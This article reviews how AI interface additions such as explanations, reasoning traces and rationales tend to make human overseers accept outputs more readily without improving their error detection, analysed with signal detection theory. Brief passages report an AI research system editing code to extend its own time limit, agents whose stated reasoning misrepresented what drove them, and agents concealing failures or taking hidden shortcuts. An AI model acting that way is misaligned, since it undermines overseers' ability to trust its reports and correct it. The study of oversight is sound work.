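# Interfaces that raise operator trust without raising operator accuracy

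## What an overseer does and what the interface is supposed to add

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight of AI systems as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The person who does this is the overseer, or operator. An override is their decision to reject or change what the system has produced.

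Overseers rarely see the inner workings of the system. They see an interface that shows the output, often with additions such as an explanation, a confidence percentage, a log of steps or a chatty first-person voice. Designers include these partly to help people learn when to accept an output and when to override it. In many experiments, the additions instead made people accept the output more often, or feel surer about accepting it, without making them better at catching its mistakes.

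### Three overseers

Many electrocardiogram (ECG) machines print a suggested diagnosis next to the tracing of a patient's heartbeat. If the machine suggests "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, a doctor who accepts the diagnosis may well prescribe anticoagulants, which prevent clots but make bleeding more likely. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, recounts cases in which clinicians accepted this diagnosis from the machine when it was wrong, and some patients got drugs they did not need. Yet the doctor is well placed to catch the error, because she has the tracing in front of her, knows how to read it, and can check it quickly.

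A screener at MIT Solve has less to check a recommendation against. MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for social ventures, with up to $1 million in funding, and its screeners read the entries first and decide which advance to the next round. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment inside the 2024 global health competition, in which 72 experts and 156 community screeners judged 48 entries against a standard rubric. Depending on the condition, a screener saw the entry alone, with a pass or fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. Some of the rubric concerned facts, which a screener could look for in the application. The rest was a matter of opinion, where she had only her own judgement to set against the recommendation.

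A biologist can hand a whole analysis to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions, and review the work once it is finished. Passi and Singh (2026) call this post-hoc auditing in *The Oversight Fallacy*. They did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary laboratory tasks, including running an analysis, drawing a plot and updating a results file. The team examines the agents' outputs, logs and traces afterwards rather than watching them continuously. It sometimes finds that a task that looked complete rests on a shortcut or on misaligned data.

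Passi and Singh also retell a case involving Sakana AI's "AI Scientist", a 2024 system that automates research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster, as it should have. A reviewer who looked only at the final result could easily have missed this. The biologist has delegated the choice of method along with the labour, so the single output she sees contains many decisions that she did not make and may not be able to see.

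### Four outcomes

In the simplest case an output is either right or wrong, and the overseer either accepts it or overrides it.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct override |

If the patient does have atrial fibrillation, agreeing with the machine is a correct acceptance and crossing out the diagnosis is underreliance. If the patient's rhythm is normal, accepting the printout is overreliance. Rejecting it is a correct override only if the doctor's replacement diagnosis is better, because a doctor who substitutes another wrong diagnosis has spotted the error without correcting it.

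The two kinds of mistake are seldom equally harmful. When a screener wrongly fails a good entry, it is probably lost, while the next round gives another chance to catch a weak entry that she wrongly passed. An interface that makes screeners stricter could therefore do harm even if they pass fewer weak entries.

The table also assumes that someone can tell which outputs were right. A cardiologist can usually do this for the ECG. Nobody can do it in the same way for the opinion part of the rubric, and Lane and colleagues point out that the quality of a creative idea may stay hard to measure even after someone has put it into practice. The agent's work is hard to judge for a different reason, because the agent can reach a correct number by a method that no biologist would defend. Whether that output counts as right depends on whether the biologist wanted just a number or a finding she can defend.

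The left-hand column also puts a doctor who diagnosed atrial fibrillation before looking at the printout in the same cell as a doctor who copied it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain that a count of acceptances cannot separate people who judged the advice from people who happened to agree with it. Many experimenters therefore now ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's answer and see who changes their mind.

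### Trust, reliance and the right override

People in the field often use "trust" for everything in the table, which causes much confusion. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, meaning whether and how often the person follows the system. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the second step and reliance is the last, so other factors can interfere between them.

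The doctor's trust in the ECG software does not by itself determine whether she relies on it. She may think poorly of the software and still sign off its diagnosis because the waiting room is full. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people do sometimes accept advice despite reservations about the system that gives it. Or she may think well of the software and still read every tracing herself because she trusts her own eye more. Lee and See list self-confidence, workload and the effort of engaging the automation among the factors that affect whether trust in a machine leads to its use.

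An overseer's trust in the software and her reliance on it are weak evidence of whether she overrides the right cases. Suppose a questionnaire shows that she trusts it and a tally shows that she follows it nine times in ten. Both results would be the same whether the one output she rejected was the machine's only error or one of its successes. The relevant skill is discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. It is separate from her acceptance threshold, which is how good an output must look before she accepts it.

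Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong. The term describes an outcome, and does not always imply that the overseer was careless. If checking takes a lot of time or effort and errors are rare, a sensible person will skip some checks and occasionally accept something false.

Automation bias is narrower and less excusable. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe it as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, so that people favour its output even when other information contradicts it. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types, using a simulated flight task in which people watched several gauges with the help of an automated monitor. People made an omission error if they did nothing when a gauge moved into its red zone and the monitor stayed silent. They made a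 commission error if they took an action that the monitor called for but the gauges contradicted. Omission errors are easy to forget if one thinks of oversight as accepting or rejecting suggestions. A doctor whose software flags nothing has also received an output, and she accepts it by moving on to the next patient.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this literature, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. If that is even roughly right, it is a reason to look to interface design for help.

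The best result oversight can achieve is complementary performance, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. This is possible only if they tend to make mistakes on different cases and the overseer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose the ECG software misreads ten tracings in a hundred. The doctor's overrides fix six of those, but she also changes seven readings that were correct. Together they make eleven errors, one more than the software would have made alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, treat complementary performance as a goal for the supervision of advanced AI. The person may be weaker than the system overall, but her overrides can still help on the particular cases where she is stronger.

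### Where the idea of appropriate trust came from

The concern began with cockpits and control rooms. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, and they traced much of it to false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Researchers in this field therefore treated both too much and too little reliance as failures from the start.

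Lee and See took up the same pair of failures seven years later. They describe pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the plane, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits. No general increase or decrease in trust would have helped all of these people. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", by which they meant trust that matches what the automation can do.

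Lee and See suggested that designers show operators the system's past performance, simplify its algorithms, and reveal its intermediate results in a form operators can follow. These suggestions draw on an older view that trust depends on understanding, which Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) trace to work by Muir in 1987 and Lee in 1991. In this view, operators first build an accurate mental picture of the system and can then predict what it will do. Lee and See warned that the information must also suit the way people come to trust things, which is often quick and emotional.

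Machine learning renewed interest in the idea. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the techniques that made predictions more accurate also made them harder to explain, which prompted work on helping users fit their trust to the output. Much of that work is called explainable AI, a family of methods that add to a model's output some account of why the model gave it. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of explainable AI in decision-making, reports that earlier studies tried to maximise how far people followed AI advice, and that attention moved to appropriate reliance as imperfect AI advisers spread. Raees and Papangelis argue that measures of trust do not show whether reliance is appropriate, so researchers have to look separately at what people do with right advice and with wrong advice.

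### The assumption, link by link

Together, these two lines of work suggest a simple theory of how a display improves oversight. The display shows how the system works, the person's trust comes to match the system's reliability, and as a result the person overrides the right cases. The theory is reasonable and may well be true sometimes, but it can fail at each step.

The display may show nothing about how the system works. Lane and colleagues stress that the same text-generating process produced both the rationales and the recommendations in their experiment, and that screeners should treat the rationales as plausible narratives, not as a view of the model's internal workings. A screener who reads one learns what a good reason for failing the entry would sound like. The problem is worse with agents, because the record of their work can be misleading as well as incomplete. Mitchell and colleagues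 cite research on agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and on reports that concealed failures. Even an accurate record can be useless if it runs to thousands of lines and the biologist has only an afternoon to read it.

Even when the display is accurate and the overseer understands it, her trust may depend on something else. Lee and See found that trust often depends on surface features of an interface, such as layout and photographs, which have no obvious link to what the system can do. Trust can also reinforce itself, because people check a highly trusted system less often, see fewer of its faults, and so trust it even more.

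Even trust that matches reliability perfectly may not help. Suppose the ECG software is right 95 times in 100 and the doctor believes exactly that. She still can't tell which five tracings it has misread. If she has nothing else to go on, and her own guesses would be worse, she should accept all 100 readings. Lee and See partly addressed this by asking that trust also be specific, meaning that it should vary with the function and the moment. But trust specific enough to pick out the five misread tracings is less an attitude towards the software than a judgement about each tracing, and the doctor needs evidence about the tracing to make it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the dangerous version of this case, in which a usually reliable system receives an input unlike its training data and reports a low risk of cancer with high confidence, and a busy clinician stops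 looking.

An overseer who rightly doubts an output may still not override it, because doing so takes time, a better answer, and the standing to insist on it. Passi and Singh name four conditions for overseeing an agent: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. A pause button meets none of the first three. Timely intervention is difficult for the biologist, since the agent may already have overwritten her data by the time she reviews its work. Where such conditions are missing, according to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), overseers can end up rubber-stamping decisions and taking the blame for outcomes they could not influence. The law does not remove this difficulty, although the EU's AI Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative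 and Agentic AI* (2026), requires that overseers stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI.

A display can also help an overseer without relying on her trust in the model. If the screener's interface points her to the page of the application where a disputed fact appears, she can read the page and decide, and her decision depends little on her opinion of GPT-4.

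## Accepting more often versus spotting errors better

Suppose a hospital adds an explanation to its ECG printouts and the doctor starts to accept more of the readings. Her discrimination may have improved, meaning she is better at telling correct readings from wrong ones, or her threshold for accepting a reading may just have dropped. Signal detection theory gives a way to measure the two separately. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how well a listener can detect a faint tone in noise.

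Signal detection theory has since proved useful in many jobs where people sort things into two categories and sometimes make mistakes. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that part of the disagreement came from how much evidence each radiologist wanted before calling an image abnormal. They say something similar about factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually the inspectors can still see the faults as well as before but want more evidence before rejecting an item, and this calls for a different remedy than tired eyes would.

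### An impression and a threshold

The theory assumes that the overseer finds each output more or less convincing. Right outputs are more convincing on average, but some of them look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If outputs are plotted by how convincing they seem, the right ones form a bell curve, and the wrong ones form a second bell curve that sits lower on the scale and overlaps the first. The overseer accepts every output above a certain point, which is her acceptance threshold. The distance between the two curves is her discrimination.

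Nobody can observe her impressions directly, but anyone who knows which outputs were right can count what she accepted. Let H be the share of right outputs that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion is needed because a percentage point takes a larger shift near the ends of the scale. Moving acceptance from 50% to 54% takes a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, while moving it from 95% to 99% takes nearly 0.7.

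The first quantity, d' (read "d prime"), is the distance between the curves. It is 0 if the overseer accepts right and wrong outputs equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. The second, c, is her threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves. It is negative if she is lenient and positive if she is strict.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying signal detection theory to AI oversight, with errors as the signal to detect. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same convention in its formulas, so a "hit" is a corrected error. Compared with treating correct outputs as the signal, this leaves d' unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so c values from papers with different conventions can't be compared directly.

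The formulas assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that simple yes-or-no answers cannot confirm this, and that if the assumption is false, d' will change even when only the threshold has moved. A small difference in d' is therefore weak evidence of a change in how well operators spot errors.

### A hundred tracings and two displays

Suppose the hospital tries two displays for the same ECG software, which misreads ten tracings in a hundred. With display A, the doctor accepts 80% of the right diagnoses and 50% of the wrong ones. With display B, she accepts 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones.

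| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 85.5 |
| Wrong diagnoses rejected, out of 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 77 | 87.5 |
| Discrimination, d' | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Threshold, c | −0.42 | −1.24 |

(The half diagnosis is an average over many batches.)

Overall accuracy can rise while oversight gets worse. A hospital that tracked only the share of correct decisions would choose display B, which raises that share by more than ten points. But the doctor now catches two errors instead of five. Her d' has hardly changed, so she is about as good as before at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones. She has become much more lenient, and because 90 of the 100 diagnoses are right, accepting more of them raises her share of correct decisions.

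This also happens with real data. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining people with an AI across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. In the usual arrangement, the AI advises and the person decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. The alternative was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the alternative's gains on those cases outweighed its losses on the rest.

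### When deferring is the right policy

Judging an overseer by the errors she catches is open to a serious objection. If the software is right more often than she is, she should defer to it, and a display that gets her to defer more is successful. In the example, the software alone gets 90 diagnoses right, but the doctor's review lowers that to 77 with display A and 87.5 with display B. Judged by correct diagnoses alone, the best display would make her accept everything the software proposed.

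In some settings the objection is correct. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from an AI. According to Berger and colleagues, the AI was right on 87% of the reviews and unaided people on 51%. Participants would have done better by always following the AI, whichever explanation they saw. Even an ideal decision-maker, who knew when to prefer the person's opinion to the AI's, would have done little better than the AI alone.

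People can also be too reluctant to accept advice. When participants in Berger and colleagues' datasets disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. Treating these pooled figures as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d' of roughly 0.4 and a c of roughly 0.6, so these people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. A display that only lowered their threshold for accepting advice would probably have helped them.

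Deferring to the system is right if it is better than the person overall, the person can't tell which of its outputs are wrong, and rejecting a correct output does about as much harm as accepting a wrong one. The last condition is the most likely to fail in a hospital, where a needless rejection may take ten minutes of a colleague's time and an accepted error may wrongly put a patient on anticoagulants.

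If an accepted error does k times as much harm as a needless rejection, the total harm per hundred tracings, measured in needless rejections, is 18 + 5k with display A, 4.5 + 8k with display B, and 10k when the operator accepts everything. Accepting everything does the least harm when k is below 2.25, display B when k is between 2.25 and 4.5, and display A when k is above 4.5. At k = 10 the totals are 68 for display A, 84.5 for display B and 100 for accepting everything, so display A does the least harm even though it has the lowest accuracy.

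The same reasoning shows where the doctor ought to set her threshold. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, treat the payoff of each outcome and the frequency of each kind of case as separate inputs to such a decision. With the costs defined as above, the best threshold is

c = ln(k × wrong / right) / d'

where "wrong" and "right" are the numbers of wrong and right outputs. At k = 1 and a d' of 0.84, this gives a c of −2.6, and the doctor should accept nearly 99% of the wrong diagnoses. At k = 9 the costs exactly offset the rarity of errors, and c is 0. She should then accept about two thirds of the right diagnoses and one third of the wrong ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* accordingly defines overreliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes", which seems better than any fixed rate of acceptance,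 because the right rate depends on what the errors cost.

Rare errors are also harder to catch because people tend to miss rare things more often, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made this worse, because most of them leaned towards "non-cancerous". The students knew the proportion in advance, so leaning that way was a sensible way to get many answers right, but it also led them to miss cancers. The students were not overseeing an AI, but a doctor whose software is right nine times in ten is in much the same position, and a second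 doctor may not catch the errors she misses.

### Which of the two a display changes

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both quantities in an experiment where 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some had no help. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with additions such as an explanation. Another group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation.

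All three displays with a recommendation lowered the threshold, by 0.19 when the recommendation came alone and by 0.34 when an explanation came with it. The tools without a recommendation did not change the threshold significantly. Neither overall accuracy nor d' differed significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the displays' effect.

Their d' measures how well people spotted the theme, not how well they spotted the AI's mistakes. The shift also may not have been harmful, because people without help were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (c was about 1.16) and the recommendations moved them nearer to neutral. Benk and Miller add that experts were as susceptible as novices, since knowledge of the task improved d' but had no effect on the threshold. But they compared members of the public who knew more or less about the task, and professionals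 might behave differently.

If displays mostly move the threshold, it matters how much a better threshold could improve decisions. Guo and colleagues measured this for an experiment with law-school admission questions, in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. They first calculated the score of an ideal decision-maker who always knew whether to back the person or the AI. They then recalculated the score with the decision-maker accepting the AI's answer exactly as often as the participants had, but still in the best cases. The drop in score is the loss from accepting too often or too rarely. The gap between this lower score and the participants' actual score is the loss from accepting in the wrong cases.

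The participants over-relied on the AI, but this lowered their performance very little. Almost all of the performance loss came from accepting its advice in the wrong cases, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. Guo and colleagues fitted their ideal decision-maker to the same answers they scored it on, which makes it somewhat too good, but a more cautious version led them to the same conclusion. For these participants, a display that corrected their general level of trust would have left most of the loss.

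### Exam problems that people could not check

An experiment by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, shows how much the choice of measure matters. They tested whether the text accompanying a language model's answer helps people judge that answer when they can't work it out themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problem.

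The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a model whose reasoning traces users can read in full. Each participant saw eight problems, four that the model had answered correctly and four incorrectly, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set. Participants received $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgment.

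The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. A second also saw the full reasoning trace, and a third saw another model's summary of the trace. A fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, written afterwards by a model told to defend it. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and then reasons it might be wrong. The model that wrote these explanations did not need to find an actual mistake. For an integral that R1 had solved correctly, it argued against the answer by listing slips that someone could have made.

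The first three columns of figures below come from Palod and colleagues, who use "false trust" to mean the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The values of d' and c follow from the two acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
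| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. They say only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures do not support this contrast, because by d' the trace improved discrimination about as much as the two-sided explanation did. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%, the same as with no explanation. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, which Palod and colleagues attribute to those people's limited knowledge of the subjects.

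Traces and two-sided explanations differ mainly in people's threshold for accepting an answer. People who read traces could tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than people who saw only the answer, but they were also more lenient, so they accepted wrong answers about as often. If they had kept the answer-only group's threshold, the formulas imply that they would have accepted about 68% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, almost exactly the rates for people who saw two-sided explanations.

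Which display is better then depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally harmful, the displays tie, since Palod and colleagues report the same accuracy for both, 60.4%. If accepting a wrong answer is worse, the two-sided explanation is better. The F1 score, which gives equal weight to the share of right answers that people accept and the share of accepted answers that are right, is higher for the trace (0.658 against 0.631). A version that gives more weight to the second share is higher for the two-sided explanation (0.606 against 0.589). Half of the answers in this experiment were wrong, far more than most overseers would meet. If only one in ten were wrong and people accepted at the same rates, the trace would be the better choice until accepting a wrong answer was about nine times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The prevalence effect might well change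 those rates, though.

There is still some evidence that traces persuade readers. After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted most answers, whether right (55 of 62) or wrong (43 of 51; all counts are calculated from the published percentages). When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 20 of 38 right answers and only 11 of 49 wrong ones. Participants therefore distinguished right answers from wrong ones mostly when they found the trace unhelpful. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, and rejecting an answer may have made them more inclined to call its reasoning unhelpful.

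The effect of the explanations also depended on what people already knew. Those who said they knew the answer at once did best with no explanation, judging 80% of answers correctly. Those who might have solved the problem with more time did best with the two-sided explanation, at 64.0%, though the trace was close behind at 61.7%. Among those who could not solve it, the group for whom the experiment was designed, the trace gave the highest accuracy, 58.9%, and the lowest false trust.

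Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The margin on each d' is about 0.36, so the value for traces could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9. The trace's advantage over the bare answer is 0.42 and the two-sided explanation's is 0.38, each with a margin of 0.5, so neither is clearly different from zero. The true margins are probably wider, because each person contributed eight judgments and half of the problems were the same for everyone.

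## Explanations attached to a recommendation

An explanation normally comes with a recommendation, and the recommendation can change a person's decision by itself. Benk and Miller found that a bare yes or no from the AI made people more likely to say that a theme was present. To find out what an explanation adds, an experimenter has to compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained.

### What a bare answer does

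*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also consult a language model, which gave a short answer. The experimenters picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model was almost always wrong.

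In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with pre-recorded AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, they declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for people who saw no advice.

The advice also led people to give wrong answers to questions they would have got right without it. When no money was at stake, participants answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the only experiment that measured confidence, the average on a 100-point scale was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

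In three of the experiments, some participants won ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. This helped a little. In the fourth experiment, participants with the AI consulted it less often when money was at stake (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), got more answers right (16% instead of 11%), and declined more questions (8% instead of 2%). Participants with the same stakes and no AI declined 41%. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but the stakes raised that willingness by similar amounts with and without the AI.

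Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that deferring to such a poor adviser cannot be sensible delegation. Someone who has usually found chatbots right about films could reasonably trust this one, which did badly because the experimenters chose questions to make it fail. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. The experiments also cannot measure how well people discriminate between right and wrong answers, because the AI gave almost no right ones. They do show how low people's threshold for accepting an answer can be when it comes without an explanation.

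### What an overseer can check

Three forms of explanation are common: highlighted features, similar examples and written rationales. They give an overseer quite different things to check.

Highlighted features are the parts of an input that mattered most to the model's output, such as words or sentences in a book review, or income and past defaults in a loan application. LIME, a popular method, estimates how much each part contributed by removing parts of the input and recording how the prediction changes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the AI wrongly classed a book review as positive and the display highlighted the review's most positive sentence. The review ends negatively, and a reader who stops at the highlight will miss that.

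Similar examples are earlier cases that resemble the present one. The ECG doctor might see two old tracings that the software treats as close to the new one, with the software's diagnosis and the correct diagnosis for each. She can check whether the tracings look alike to her and whether the software read them correctly. If it misread both, she has a reason to doubt it now, even if she knows nothing about how it works. But working out how each old case bears on the new one takes effort, which is partly why Bansal and colleagues chose highlights over examples for their text tasks.

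Some evidence suggests that examples work better than highlighted features. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tests whether AI models can stand in for human participants by comparing them with earlier results from people. The tasks were to guess a person's income bracket and to guess an occupation from a short biography. On both, people who saw similar examples did better than people who saw highlighted features. On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction with highlights did worse than people with no AI. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is fair because both came with a prediction, but the paper gives only the displays' ranking, not the size of the gaps.

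A written rationale states reasons in ordinary language. A typical one might recommend a diagnosis of appendicitis because the patient has pain in the lower right abdomen and a high white blood cell count. A doctor can check both findings against the notes and ask whether they support the diagnosis. What she can't see is a finding that the rationale leaves out. To look for one she must read the notes herself, and at that point the rationale has saved her little work. People are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*

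Rationales from language models are easy to read, but this does not seem to make them more useful. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment in which adding such rationales to the AI's prediction did not meaningfully change people's accuracy, however persuasive the rationales were.

### A person and an AI of equal skill

By 2021, researchers had reported several experiments in which explanations made people more accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that in all the experiments they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people using its help. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%. In another, people guessing incomes scored 65% unaided and 73% with help, while the AI alone scored 75%.

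If an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, including an explanation with nothing useful in it. Experiments with such an AI can't show whether explanations help people notice when it is wrong.

Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to people's. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative. In pilot tests, people correctly judged 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews, so the experimenters chose 50 reviews of each kind on which the AI was right 84% of the time. A third task used 20 questions from a law-school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people had scored 67%.

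About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage, and the rest also saw an explanation of either the recommended answer or the two most likely answers. Explanations were highlights in the text for the reviews and arguments of one or two sentences for the law-school questions. Participants on the review tasks earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not reach by copying the AI.

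Every group with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone, a result called complementary performance. None of the explanations significantly improved the results further on any task. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% unaided, 89% with the recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when highlights for the recommended answer were added.

The overall difference was small because two larger effects mostly offset each other. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They accepted more of its advice in both cases, as they would if the explanation had made them more willing to accept advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

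For the law-school questions, this is partly due to the experiment's design. The experimenters took explanations of the correct answers from a preparation book, shortened them, and then wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same tone and at the same length. Participants could still find the flaw in a bad argument, but they couldn't tell from its style that it was wrong. The design is reasonably realistic, because language models can also argue fluently for wrong answers.

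On the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people got right unaided, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw these obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. They could learn this because they found out after every answer whether they had been right, whereas a doctor reading ECGs may not find out for weeks, if at all.

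The findings about wrong advice are based on very few mistakes. An AI that is right on 84% of 50 reviews makes eight errors, and one that is right on 65% of 20 questions makes seven. Everyone doing a task saw the same errors. A hundred people per group is enough to measure precisely how people respond to those errors, but it provides much less evidence about how they would respond to others. The difference between the beer and book results could come from which eight reviews the AI got wrong.

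Bansal and colleagues also tried matching the explanation to the AI's confidence. Their adaptive display explained only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and the top two answers when it was not. On the review tasks, seven of the AI's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half, so the display explained the other answer in nearly all the cases where people needed it. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a person who doubts an answer still has to find the right one.

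On the law-school questions, 63% of participants who saw the adaptive display said the AI had helped them, compared with 45% of those who saw only its recommendation and confidence. The experiment detected no difference in accuracy between the two groups. A company that chose its interface by asking users what helped would have picked the adaptive display, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

The baseline in these experiments was demanding because even people without an explanation saw the AI's confidence. Later experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues compared written explanations with a bare probability. People caught more errors with the probability, although the differences between displays fell just short of statistical significance in the revised analysis, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026).

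### Medical students and explained diagnoses

Bansal and colleagues recorded people's final answers. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues also recorded what people thought before they received the advice, which shows how much the advice changed their minds. The participants were 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each worked through 15 cases from a bank used in medical education, for 3,855 decisions in all.

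For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses. They then saw advice from ChatGPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time, and divided the points again. Half the students saw only the advice, and half also saw clinical reasons for it. Under the scoring rule, students earned the most, on average, by reporting what they really believed, and good answers also increased a donation to patients.

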